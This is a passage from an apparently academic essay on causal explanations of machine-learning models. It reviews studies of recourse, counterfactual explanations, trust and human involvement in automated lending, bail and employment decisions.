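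"Her predicted risk is low because she has asthma" is a faithful explanation of such a model. If an analyst deletes asthma from the patient's file, the predicted risk goes up, so asthma is a cause of the output. But a doctor who sent her home because of this explanation could kill her. Suppose that 10% of patients without asthma die, and that asthmatic patients die in 5% of cases with intensive care and 30% without it. If the model predicts a 5% risk for her and the hospital sends her home because that is low, her risk rises to 30%.

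As long as hospitals respond to asthma with intensive care, having asthma may really make a patient with pneumonia less likely to die, so it isn't quite right to say that the model mistook a correlation for a cause. But the hospital wants to know what would happen if it treated the patient differently, and the model has no input for treatment. Adding one might not help, because if every asthmatic patient in the records went to intensive care, there is no data on what happens to those who don't.

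### When a model's curve shows a real effect

Analysts often use a partial dependence plot to show how a model's output depends on one input. They set that input to the same value for everyone in the data, leave the other inputs unchanged and average the outputs, then repeat this for other values. Interventional Shapley values use the same kind of average.

Zhao and Hastie (2021), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that this calculation matches a formula that Pearl uses for the effect of setting a variable from outside, known as the adjustment formula:

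P(Y = 1 | do(X = x)) = sum over c of P(Y = 1 | X = x, C = c) × P(C = c)

Y is the outcome, X is the input of interest and C stands for the other inputs. The formula sorts people into groups that share the same C, takes the frequency of the outcome among those in each group who have X = x, and averages these frequencies according to the size of the groups. An analyst can therefore read the curve as an effect in the world if four conditions hold:

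- The model's predictions match the true frequencies.
- C includes enough of the factors that affect both X and Y to remove their influence on the comparison.
- C includes nothing that X itself affects.
- Every group contains some people who have X = x.

The 1,000 imaginary borrowers from earlier show what the second condition does. A model that knows only whether borrowers have moved predicts a default rate of 14% for those who moved and 6.5% for those who stayed, so its curve rises. A model that also knows who lost their job predicts 24% for those who did and 4% for those who didn't, whether or not they moved. A fifth of the borrowers lost their job, so the average is

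0.2 × 24% + 0.8 × 4% = 8%

for movers and stayers alike. The curve is flat, which is correct, since moving has no effect on default in this example. Both models predict accurately from the inputs they have, but only the second gives the right answer about moving.

The third condition is easy to break by adding too many variables to the model. Losing a job causes people to miss payments, and lenders like to include missed payments in their models because those payments predict default well. But when the analyst changes the entry for job loss, she leaves the missed payments as they are. The curve then leaves out any harm that job loss does through missed payments, and could make losing a job look almost harmless.

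A bank therefore usually can't interpret all of a model's curves as causal effects. The model must include job loss to show the effect of missed payments, but it must leave out missed payments to show the full effect of job loss. A bank that sends an applicant a list of several factors from one model would have to check each factor separately. However accurate the model is, this check depends on knowing what affects what, which Zhao and Hastie say must come from knowledge of the subject, usually in the form of a causal diagram.

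### Advice that an applicant can act on

A refused loan applicant needs some causal knowledge to act on an explanation, even if she doesn't care what causes default. Computer scientists use "recourse" to mean a person's ability to get a better decision by changing things within her control. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021) argue that counterfactual explanations are a poor guide to recourse because they describe how her file would have to differ rather than what she could do to change it.

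Their example is the one that Beckers adapted, in which the bank lends if salary plus five times savings is at least 225,000. The applicant has a salary of 75,000 and savings of 25,000, and her savings rise by 0.3 for each extra unit she earns. Changing only the salary in the formula would suggest that she needs 25,000 more. To find out what a raise would really do, an analyst follows the usual steps for a counterfactual in a structural causal model:

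1. Work out what is particular to this applicant. A salary of 75,000 accounts for 22,500 of her savings, so the other 2,500 must come from something else, perhaps a gift.
2. Set her salary to a new value, s, and keep the 2,500.
3. Recalculate her savings, which are now 0.3s + 2,500, and put both figures into the bank's formula.

She gets the loan if s + 5 × (0.3s + 2,500) is at least 225,000, so her salary must be at least 85,000. She needs a raise of only 10,000, because each extra unit of salary adds 1 to her total directly and another 1.5 through her savings.

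| | Salary | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 75,000 | 25,000 | 200,000 |
| Salary changed in the formula only | 100,000 | 25,000 | 225,000 |
| Actual raise of 10,000 | 85,000 | 28,000 | 225,000 |
| Actual raise of 25,000 | 100,000 | 32,500 | 262,500 |

If the bank tells her to earn 25,000 more, she may give up on a loan that she could have had for much less effort. In other cases the advice is insufficient. Suppose the bank also counts years in the same job in an applicant's favor. She gets her raise by moving to another employer, which resets her years to zero, and the bank refuses her again even though she followed the advice in its letter.

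The better advice depends on the figure of 0.3, which the bank has to estimate. If this applicant saves only a tenth of any extra income, a raise of 10,000 brings her total to 215,000 and she is still refused. In *Algorithmic Recourse under Imperfect Causal Knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove that nobody can guarantee recourse in general without knowing the true equations, and a bank rarely knows how a particular customer's savings respond to her salary. If the rule is as simple as this one, it would be safer to tell the applicant the rule and let her work out how a raise would affect her savings.

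### Getting approved without becoming likelier to repay

A change can also win the applicant a loan without making her any more likely to repay it. For example, an applicant loses her job, moves in with her parents, and then applies to the bank whose model uses only recent moves. The model gives her a score of 14%, and the bank refuses her. According to a correct counterfactual explanation, she would have got the loan if she had moved after applying, but her risk of default would still have been 24%.

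Conversely, if she finds a new job, she becomes much more likely to repay, but her score stays at 14%. The bank's explanation gives her a reason to change her address but not to look for work.

An applicant who only wants the loan needs to know the causes of the output, so for her this isn't a mistake. But she may be worse off with a loan that she has a one in four chance of defaulting on. The bank is worse off too, and more so if many applicants follow the same advice, because a low score will then no longer indicate the low risk it once did. A bank that wants its explanations to help people borrow safely should recommend changes that improve both the score and the chance of repayment. To find those changes, it needs to know what causes default.

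### An office plant and a higher salary

People who want to change the outcome itself can go wrong if they treat the causes of a prediction as causes in the world. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether counterfactual explanations lead people to make this mistake. They asked people in the UK and Ireland to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted to earn more.

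The first experiment had 93 participants in three groups. One group only considered nine factors in relation to salary. Another also read that an AI system had used Tom's details to predict that he earned less than £30,000. The last group read the prediction and a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the AI would have put Tom's salary at £30,000 or more if he had owned an office plant. Some factors, such as an advanced degree, plausibly raise pay, some, such as the plant, look irrelevant, and some, such as renting a penthouse, are more likely to result from high pay.

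For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected employees with it to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it to try to raise his salary. The first question is about association and the second is about intervention. Reading about the AI's prediction raised the answers to the first question, and adding explanations didn't raise them significantly further. But participants who saw the explanations gave stronger recommendations than either of the other groups.

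The effect was small. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups for two factors, having a degree and choosing between the public and private sectors, perhaps because most people already thought these affected pay. The effect came from the other seven factors, where it did more harm.

In the second experiment, half of the 271 participants also read a note warning that correlation doesn't imply causation. For participants who saw explanations, the note added that these described correlations the AI had found, not what causes higher salaries. Without the note, explanations again made people more willing to recommend the steps. People who saw both the explanations and the note recommended the steps no more strongly than people who had seen only the prediction.

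A bank or hospital could easily add such a note, but it may work less well than it did in the study, where participants saw it on a page of its own and again before the questions. A customer might see it only once, at the bottom of a letter. Recommendations were also lower with the note for almost all the factors, so a warning that stops people from buying office plants might also put them off a degree that would have helped. For some explanations, the note would be wrong. Telling a refused applicant that her savings were only correlated with the decision would mislead her, because the bank's program did use them, and more savings would have got her the loan.

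The experiment doesn't show how often people would act on such advice. Participants risked nothing by recommending a plant to an imaginary friend, and some may have assumed that the experimenters included the explanations because they were useful. Tešić and Hahn also made up the explanations. In these, any one of nine changes would have flipped the prediction, which would be unusual for a real model. They expect a larger effect on topics people know less about, where fewer existing beliefs would interfere, but they haven't tested this.

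### Counsellors who disagree with the model

Professionals usually have beliefs about what causes what. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability’s Gain is Optimality’s Loss?*, studied how explanations interact with such beliefs at a European public employment service. Counsellors there assess how likely each newly unemployed person is to stay out of work for a year or more. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors at six job centres saw a model's rating of low, medium or high risk, kept or changed it, and rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. At three of the centres, chosen at random, they also saw the six inputs that, according to SHAP, contributed most to the rating.

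The researchers inferred the counsellors' beliefs from their assessments, which depended most on seven factors, including age and whether someone received a social integration subsidy. They then compared average confidence in cases where at least four of the model's six main inputs were among these seven with average confidence in cases where none were.

| | No inputs matched | Four or more matched |
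|---|---|---|
| No explanation shown | 3.88 | 3.73 |
| Explanation shown | 3.63 | 3.77 |

Wan and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. They describe it as a relative increase in confidence when explanations match beliefs. The increase is mostly relative because a matching explanation raised confidence by only 0.03, while one that matched nothing lowered it by 0.25. This can still lead to unfair treatment. If two people have the same risk and a counsellor has one place on a training course, she may give it to the person whose explanation made sense to her.

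In a second paper on the same experiment, *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) followed up what happened to the unemployed people, so they could check whether the counsellors were right. They looked for a factor on which the model and the counsellors disagreed, and found college education. The model associated college with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, but counsellors tended to lower the risk rating of people who had been to college.

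Among 5,728 cases that the model rated as high risk, final assessments were 3.5 percentage points less accurate at the centres with explanations when college education wasn't among the inputs shown. When it was shown, they were a further 10.4 points less accurate. Most of this further loss came from cases where counsellors changed the model's rating. Counsellors who saw college education in the explanation and kept the rating became more confident, while those who changed it became less confident.

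The counsellors may have been right that a degree helps people find work. Graduates who register at a job centre could still be more likely to stay unemployed than others with similar records, perhaps because those who find work easily never register. In that case, the counsellors mistakenly used a belief about causes to make a prediction. This is the opposite of the mistake made by the doctor who uses an association to decide on a treatment and sends an asthmatic patient home. Showing the counsellors which inputs the model had used drew their attention to the disagreement but did not explain why it existed. Wan and colleagues therefore want counsellors to learn how developers trained the model and why it might associate college with higher risk. They also note that in other settings, people's beliefs might contain useful information that the model lacks, so disagreement would improve decisions.

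The researchers randomised job centres rather than counsellors, and there are only 20 ways to pick three centres out of six, so a chance difference between the centres could explain some of both results. They reply that the effect on confidence grew with the number of matching inputs, which would be an odd coincidence if differences between centres had caused it. That reply doesn't apply to the loss of accuracy, which depends on a single disputed factor.

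### Beliefs that outlast the explanation

An explanation may also change what a loan officer believes about borrowers in general. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2021) tested this with 607 people who played an investment game for money. The player could keep 10 units or invest them with a borrower, who would either repay 20 or keep everything. The borrowers' choices came from people in an earlier study, and players saw ten characteristics of each borrower, such as gender, patience and competitiveness.

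Players first made ten decisions on their own, then 20 with help from an AI that predicted whether the borrower would repay and was right about 70% of the time. About half the players also saw coloured bars that showed how much each characteristic counted for or against repayment. The bars came from LIME, a feature attribution method that fits a simple linear model to a complicated model's outputs for cases close to the one in question. Finally, players decided again about the original ten borrowers, without the AI. They didn't see how their investments had turned out until the end, so they couldn't use the results to learn which characteristics mattered.

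The bars showed competitiveness, patience and gender as the characteristics with the most weight, and being male as evidence against repayment. Players who saw the bars gave these three characteristics more weight, and still did so after the AI was gone. A one-standard-deviation difference in competitiveness affected their decisions by 5.2 percentage points more at the end than at the beginning, and the increase for gender was 2.7 points.

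Agreeableness (how warm and considerate a borrower was) was one of the biggest influences on players' decisions at the start, but the bars showed it as fairly unimportant. Players gave it less weight while they could see the bars, then went back to their old habits. Bauer and colleagues conclude that people adopt the parts of an explanation that support their existing beliefs and drop the parts that contradict a strong belief. They tested this directly by comparing players who had ranked agreeableness first with those who hadn't. The result fit their conclusion but could be due to chance. The lasting changes occurred mostly among players who thought the AI was right at least 75% of the time.

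This differs somewhat from the mistake Tom's advisers made. The players had to predict who would repay, and a reliable association is as good as a cause for that purpose. If competitive people really did repay less often, it was sensible to learn this from the AI. The risk is that people apply the association where it doesn't hold. In the published version of *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) report that the changes in belief did affect decisions in related areas. They also repeated the work with 153 property professionals, who estimated asking prices for German flats, and describe the two studies' results as consistent.

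An explanation can therefore affect bank applicants whom the model never scores. A loan officer who sees every day that being male counts against applicants may start to judge men in general more harshly. The bank could remove gender from the model, but as with ethnicity, other inputs may correlate with it. The officer would then see only those inputs in the explanations and draw her own conclusions about them.

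### When people get the true causes

The explanations discussed so far describe a model, and people went wrong when they took them to describe the world. In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) tested whether correct information about the world's causes improves everyday choices, and found that it sometimes makes them worse.

In their first experiment, 1,718 people in the United States advised a new student who wanted to avoid putting on weight. They could suggest a healthy diet, a half-hour walk every weekend, less television or less time with friends. Diet was the correct answer. Some participants also saw information about what influences body weight, either in a short text or in a diagram with arrows between causes and effects. Diet was chosen by 88.8% of those who saw neither, 82.7% of those who saw the text and 80.1% of those who saw the diagram.

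The researchers suspected that the information interfered with what people already believed about weight, so they tried a question about managing type 2 diabetes, which most people have never had to do. A diagram raised correct answers from 69.9% to 86.6% among participants without the disease. Correct answers fell from 61.5% to 50% among those who had it, but there were only 23 of them, so the fall could easily be due to chance. A third experiment found similar results for weight and for people without diabetes. In that experiment, the diagram also lowered the share of people who were very confident about weight from 82.6% to 69.5%, and raised the share who were very confident about diabetes from 41.7% to 68.8%.

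In a fourth experiment, people showed that they could use causal information, answering about 80% of questions correctly when the diagrams or texts concerned things they couldn't have known about, such as the switches on an imaginary conveyor belt. But when the question was how a man close to retirement should reduce the risk to his savings, causal information lowered correct answers from 70.3% to 58%, whether or not participants had made decisions about a retirement plan themselves. On a new question about preventing diabetes, causal information helped people without the disease less than it had before. The diagram seemed to help them a little, though not significantly, and the text didn't help at all.

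Each of these results depends on one or two questions for which the researchers had chosen a correct answer. Someone who reads in a diagram that exercise affects weight and then recommends a weekly walk has used the information, though not very well. Zheng and colleagues also couldn't observe how participants reached their answers, so their explanation that new information clashes with old beliefs remains a hypothesis.

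If it is right, a bank could give two applicants the same true account of what causes people to default and help only one of them. Someone applying for her first loan might learn from that account. Someone who has managed a household budget for 30 years might do better with the bank's rule and the figures from her own file, which she can check against what she already knows.

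## Whether explanations raise trust, and whether the trust is deserved

Researchers can test whether people need a causal explanation before they trust an automated decision by giving one group a causal explanation, giving other groups a different explanation or none, and asking everyone how much they trust the system. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) did this in *Features of Explainability* with an app that judges whether someone has drunk too much alcohol to drive.

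### Two explanations from a drink-driving app

The 127 participants read how much imaginary drinkers had drunk and over how long, along with each drinker's weight, gender and whether they had a full stomach. In each of 40 cases, participants guessed whether the app would put the person over or under the limit, then saw its answer. One group also saw a counterfactual explanation, such as "John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4". Another group saw what the researchers call a causal explanation, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". A control group saw only the answer. Everyone then predicted the app's answers in 40 new cases without any help, and filled in two eight-item questionnaires, one on trust and one on satisfaction.

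| Group | Trust (8 to 40) | Satisfaction (8 to 40) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 26.15 | 27.83 | 63.6% |
| No explanation | 23.12 | 25.86 | 59.0% |
| "Because" explanation | 20.21 | 22.79 | 61.4% |

Trust differed significantly between the two groups that got explanations, but neither group differed significantly from the people who got none. Only the counterfactual group predicted the app's decisions significantly better than the control group, in a task where guessing would be right about half the time. By the second half of the experiment, people predicted better from facts with two possible values, such as gender, than from facts such as weight, whichever explanation they had seen. A loan applicant may similarly find it easier to understand that her credit rating must go from "bad" to "good" than that it must rise from 3.4 to 4.6.

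"Because he drank 4 units" is a thin causal explanation. Participants could already see that John had drunk 4 units, so the explanation added only that this number mattered. It is incomplete by Woodward's standard because it doesn't specify how much less John would have had to drink. The counterfactual explanation gives a number and describes what the app would return if someone changed one entry, so it is the more causal of the two, even without the word "because". Warren and colleagues also suspect that the "because" explanations got low ratings for giving people no new information.

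People trusted the app more when they got the fuller of two causal explanations, so the result doesn't count against causal explanations in general. A bank that tells an applicant "we refused you because your income is 28,000" is repeating a figure she wrote on the form. It would do better to tell her that 31,000 would have been enough.

The result is harder to reconcile with the claim that people don't trust automated decisions unless they get a causal explanation. The control group's average of 23.12 is just below the middle of the scale, which suggests indifference more than a refusal to trust. A good explanation may still raise trust somewhat, because a study with about 42 people per group could easily miss a real difference of three points. The researchers also report that the three groups came out in the same order on all eight items of the trust questionnaire, but this adds little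 evidence because the same people answered every item.

The participants in the experiment weren't vulnerable in the way that trust requires, because they weren't going to rely on the app's advice to drive home. A refused applicant might care much more about the explanation she is given.

In later experiments with a similar app, people again preferred counterfactual explanations to "because" explanations but predicted the app's behavior no better with them. Counterfactuals can also mislead, as in the case of Tom's office plant.

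### Understanding a system without trusting it more

A richer causal explanation can improve people's understanding of a program without changing their trust in it. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, tested a program that had learned to play StarCraft II, a game in which players build bases and armies. The researchers drew a diagram of what affects what in the game and estimated the size of each effect from the program's training games. They used the diagram and estimates to generate answers to questions such as why the program hadn't built barracks. The answer was that building a supply depot was more desirable, because the goal was to destroy more enemy units and buildings and more depots would help.

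The 120 participants watched clips of the program playing. Some could ask for these causal explanations, in a short or detailed version. Others got explanations that named the factors an action was likely to improve but didn't use a causal model, and the rest got no explanation. All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the program would do next, scoring two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know".

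| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal, short | 10.90 |
| Causal, detailed | 10.20 |
| Relevant factors only | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8, so people without explanations had learned very little. People given the short causal explanations scored significantly higher than those given no explanation and higher than those given explanations without a causal model. People given the detailed version didn't, although their average was nearly as high. This is fairly direct evidence that causal content can help people understand a system.

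In Madumal and colleagues' study of a program that plays Starcraft II, causal explanations made no significant difference to trust. Participants rated their confidence in the program and how predictable, reliable and safe they found it. The paper's abstract reads as if trust had improved, but its results section reports otherwise. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need to interact with the program more, or that it "is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If it was a poor player, an explanation that raised trust in it would have misled people. To test whether explanations raise trust only when it is deserved, the researchers would have had to vary the program's skill too, as Jacovi and Miller propose.

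A study of self-driving cars did find a small rise in trust. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a system called CEMA that explains why a car did something, such as changing lanes. CEMA rewinds the traffic scene to a moment before the car acted and simulates many ways the scene could have continued. It then checks which factors correlate with the lane change across these simulations. It might answer that changing lanes gets the car to its destination sooner and, if the passenger asks why, add that the vehicle in front is slowing down.

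In a survey of 200 people, half answered questions about their trust in self-driving cars before seeing any explanations, and half answered them afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group, a small but statistically significant difference. However, participants read CEMA's explanations mixed with explanations that other people had written, so we can't tell which kind raised trust, or whether causal content contributed.

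People who gave CEMA's explanations higher ratings also trusted self-driving cars more. Gyevnar and colleagues take this as a sign that CEMA's explanations may build trust better than those by non-experts. But people who already like self-driving cars may give higher ratings to explanations of what the cars do.

Research on causal explanation doesn't always measure whether explanations affect trust. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) presents a system that draws cause-and-effect diagrams for programs that play strategy games. In an exploratory, qualitative study, experts found the system useful for inspecting a program's overall strategy. A study like that can help improve a design, but it can't measure an effect on trust.

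### When the system's accuracy varies

People often learn something about how accurate a system is, and this may affect their trust more than any explanation. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied both the accuracy and the explanations. They built three programs that labeled tweets as offensive or not and were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. The third was so inaccurate because they trained it on reversed labels.

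Each program came in three versions. One highlighted the four words that had most influenced its label, another highlighted four random words, and the third highlighted nothing. To check that the first version's highlighting was faithful, the researchers gave the most accurate program only the four influential words. It returned the same label as for the whole tweet 98% of the time, compared with 74% when given four random words.

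The analysis covered 286 participants, who labelled 15 tweets themselves and then labelled them again while seeing a program's answers. The program's accuracy affected their trust more than the explanations did. When the program was 76% accurate, faithful highlighting did not lower trust, but random highlighting did. When it was 97% accurate, both kinds lowered trust. Faithful highlighting did not make people trust the program that was nearly always wrong.

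An explanation can lower trust in a good system by drawing attention to its limits. Papenmeier and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cramer and colleagues, which found no direct effect of transparency on trust. Cramer and colleagues suspected that what people learned about the system's limits had cancelled out any gain. Someone who sees that a program labelled a tweet correctly because of four odd words may wonder whether it will label the next one correctly.

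Participants in this experiment could read the tweets, so they could check every label. A loan officer can't see from an application whether the applicant will repay, so explanations might more easily lead her to trust a bad model. Only about 32 people used each of the nine versions. Their reported trust didn't match their behavior, which the researchers measured partly by whether people changed a correct label to the program's wrong one.

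People don't always read explanations closely enough to notice that they are empty. In a 1978 experiment that Papenmeier and colleagues discuss, Ellen Langer and others found that people agreed to a request more often if it came with a reason, almost regardless of whether the reason made sense. When agreeing had greater consequences, a meaningful reason worked better than a nonsensical one. A loan applicant who needs the money will probably read the bank's reasons carefully, but a loan officer with 80 files to review may not.

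### The average over many studies

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation between explainability and trust of 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). They give the figure as 0.194 in parts of the paper, and call it "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others. It is weak by the scale they cite. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.04, so explainability is associated with about 4% of the variation in trust.

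The narrow interval describes only the average, and results vary a good deal between studies. About 78% of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance. The true correlations have a variance of 0.009, or a standard deviation of about 0.095. If they are normally distributed, most lie within two standard deviations of the average, between roughly 0 and 0.4. The link between explainability and trust therefore ranges from almost none in some settings to fairly strong in others.

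A correlation also doesn't show that explanations produce trust. If a study asks people both how well they understand a system and how much they trust it, those who like the system may rate both highly. In the study by Cramer and colleagues, people who felt they understood the system trusted it more, but there was no evidence that transparency itself had raised their trust. A third of the 90 studies used methods such as interviews and observation instead of questionnaires, which makes it even harder to know what the average measures.

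Atf and Lewis conclude that explainability contributes to trust but isn't the main factor. They describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped develop a digital tool that showed them their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of how the tool calculated the footprints, but the account had little effect on whether they intended to use the tool. They trusted it largely because researchers had made it rather than a for-profit company. In Lee and See's terms, the residents' trust was based on the tool's purpose, not its process.

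An applicant might have a similar reason to trust a cooperative bank that she partly owns, or to distrust a lender that has cheated her neighbours, and no explanation of her score would change that. These studies fit a modest version of the psychological claim, that explanations sometimes raise trust a little, but they don't show that people withhold trust until they get an explanation.

### Trusting a model that uses race

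If explanations can raise trust, an organisation could use them to raise trust in a bad model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) showed how in *How do I fool you?*, using bail decisions. Judges in the United States decide soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant until trial, and a model can help by predicting who would flee or commit another crime.

Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students, whom they describe as domain experts, which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should and shouldn't use. The students most wanted it to leave out race and gender, and to consider whether the defendant had been in jail before and whether he had missed court dates. The researchers then built a model from the records of about 32,000 defendants that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted. The model consisted of readable if-then rules, so they could show it to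 people directly.

They also generated three other sets of rules that imitated the model's output using different facts. Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of the imitations, presented as an explanation of the model, and answered whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Agreement with the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
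| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation with none of these four facts | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation with only the two wanted facts | 98.2% | 88% |

With about ten students in each group, the exact percentages are unreliable, but chance is unlikely to produce a gap as wide as 9% to 88%. Because the students were all judging the same model, their trust varied without any change in the model's trustworthiness. The trust of those who accepted it was therefore unwarranted in Jacovi and Miller's sense.

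The trick works because some facts about people predict others. In the simplest case that Lakkaraju and Bastani consider, two facts always match, like income and postcode in the earlier example, and the explanation cites the one that the model ignores. Race rarely matches any other single fact perfectly, but a combination of several facts can come close.

An explanation that leaves out race isn't faithful to a model that uses it, however often their outputs agree. An analyst could expose the omission by changing the race in defendants' files. This supports part of the normative claim, because an explanation required to cite the causes of the output would have had to include race. The students who saw the true rules had such an explanation, and nearly all rejected the model.

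Still, the other students had no way of telling that their explanation was misleading. Many trusted the model even though they had read beforehand that the explanation was correlational and not causal. Insisting on a causal explanation doesn't protect a loan applicant either, unless someone tests the explanation against the model. Otherwise she has to take the bank's word that it is causal.

The students may also have judged the model by too narrow a standard. The rules with only the two wanted facts give the same prediction as the model for 98.2% of defendants, so a court that replaced the model with those rules would change very few predictions. Yet the students would probably have welcomed the replacement. They seem to have relied on the contract "don't use race or gender", which a model can keep while its results remain just as unequal. A correct list of the causes of the output would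 not reveal that inequality, as with a bank that deletes ethnicity from its files.

Higher trust is therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation is good. Atf and Lewis quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues, who argue that models people can read can create distrust as well as trust, and that their advantage is letting people work out which is appropriate. In the bail experiment, the model's true rules were the most useful explanation, even though they persuaded hardly anyone to trust it.

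### Whether explanations improve decisions

If explanations helped people to tell good advice from bad, people who got them should make better decisions. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people sorted cases into categories and the researchers knew the right answers. He expressed each result as

effect = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation

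where the standard deviation measures how much accuracy varies from person to person. Compared with people who worked alone, those who got an AI's advice with explanations did better by 0.52 standard deviations. Most of that benefit came from the advice. Compared with people who got advice alone, those who also got explanations did better by only 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would raise average accuracy from 70% to 70.9%.

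Even this may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which was higher if, for example, the researchers excluded many participants from the analysis or didn't describe how they assigned people to groups. The effect was 0.28 in studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk, where it was no longer statistically significant. The interval for the low-risk studies runs from −0.04 to 0.14, so a small benefit is possible, but a large one is unlikely for tasks like these.

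A gain in accuracy doesn't by itself show that explanations have made trust more warranted. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 loan files. An officer accepts its output on 90% of the files it gets right and 60% of the files it gets wrong, and decides the opposite on the rest. She makes the right decision on 72 + 8 = 80 files. Then she is given explanations, which make her more likely to agree with the model whether or not it is right. She now accepts 95% of its correct outputs and 65% of its errors, so she gets 76 + 7 = 83 files right. But she catches only 7 of the model's 20 errors, down from 8, and catching errors was the reason for showing her the files.

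Warren and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated app that recommended insulin doses. People who saw explanations of the app's rules felt they understood it better, but they were no better at predicting its recommendations. Participants also tended to follow the app's advice even when it was wrong.

Haag also compared kinds of explanation and found effects of 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for explanations that show similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals. These differences could easily be due to chance. The comparison doesn't show whether causal explanations have an advantage, because it doesn't separate them from other explanations. An attribution may describe the causes of the output or mere associations, depending on how an analyst calculates it. The estimate for counterfactuals is also very uncertain, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.21.

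Haag suggests that an explanation helps if it fits the task. Imagining how a case could have turned out differently may be very useful to someone who is learning how a system works, but useless to someone who has to sort cases quickly. This would explain how the drink-driving app's counterfactuals could help people predict the app even though counterfactuals showed no benefit in Haag's analysis, which excluded studies that asked people to predict a model.

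### Contesting and auditing decisions

Someone who favours explanations could reply that these experiments leave out the main purpose of explanations. The participants saw explanations while making decisions, whereas an applicant refused by a bank gets hers after the decision and wants to know whether the bank made a mistake. Haag excluded studies in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task, and notes that accuracy doesn't capture longer-term learning or whether people's trust matches what a system can do.

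Average accuracy is also a poor measure of the benefits of contesting decisions. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 applications a year and wrongly refuses 500 people because of false entries in their files. If explanations led 100 of them to find the mistake and get their loans, the bank's accuracy would rise by a tenth of a percentage point. The difference would be obvious to those 100 borrowers, but an experiment with a few hundred participants would be too small to detect it.

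Some evidence supports this reply. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six more law students a tool that let them ask for different explanations of the bail model, including how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model, compared with most of the students who had seen a single explanation that left out race. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations of how the input would have to change for the decision to be different were better than other explanations at helping people spot unfairness in particular cases.

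Six students aren't many, and they could query the model freely, which a refused applicant usually can't do. This freedom may have helped them more than any particular explanation did. A regulator with the same freedom could change entries and run the model herself, and she would need that access more than she would need the bank's account of how the model works. The applicant may see only the bank's explanation. She can check whether it wrongly cites a missed payment, but not whether the refusal was actually based on her address instead.

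The reply therefore supports using explanations to correct mistakes more than it supports treating them as a reason to trust each decision. An applicant might reasonably trust a bank more because other applicants can find its errors and the bank corrects them, but that trust would be warranted only if applicants do find the errors. To test whether they do, researchers could plant errors in some applicants' files, randomly assign applicants different explanations, and count how many errors each group finds and how many sound refusals it contests.

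## What counts as human involvement

The applicant whom the bank refused also asked to speak to a person. The bank could involve a person in its decisions in at least five ways:

- A loan officer makes each decision, using the model's score as advice.
- The model proposes a decision, and an officer must approve it before it takes effect.
- The model's decisions take effect at once, while an officer monitors them and can stop the system.
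- An officer hears appeals from people the model has refused.
- Analysts choose the data, the type of model and the cut-off, and nobody looks at individual files.

An officer who decides or approves is a human in the loop, because nothing happens to the applicant until that officer acts. People often describe someone who monitors the system as "on the loop" instead, because the system keeps sending out refusals even when that person is away.

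Monitors and appeal officers also notice different errors. A monitor might see that refusals doubled after a software update, but is unlikely to spot one false entry in one file. An appeal officer might well spot it, but only if the applicant complains. The officer never hears from applicants who give up, or from borrowers the bank should have refused, who have nothing to complain about.

### Testing whether a person made a difference

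We can apply the interventionist test for causes to a person as well as to an entry in a file. A person is really involved in a decision only if a different judgement by her would have changed the outcome. This extends Woodward's account, which is about causation in general, and none of the laws below uses this wording.

Two equations make this more precise:

J = j(M, F)
D = d(M, J)

Suppose a bank has a model assess an applicant, and a reviewer who can find out about the applicant also makes a judgement. The test of human involvement is whether the bank's decision would change if we changed the reviewer's judgement and kept the model's output the same.

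Whether an officer's review counts as human involvement can depend on which way the model decided. Suppose a bank lets its officers refuse applications that the model accepts, but not accept applications that the model refuses. An officer who reviews a refused application then has no influence on the outcome, even though the same officer could overturn an acceptance.

A clerk who approves every output meets the condition that the decision depend on her approval, since a refusal would not have gone out without it. But she would have approved whatever the model returned. Human involvement should therefore also require that the clerk's judgment would have been different if the facts about the applicant had been different and the model's output had stayed the same. This clerk fails that condition because nothing about the applicant would have led her to stop the refusal.

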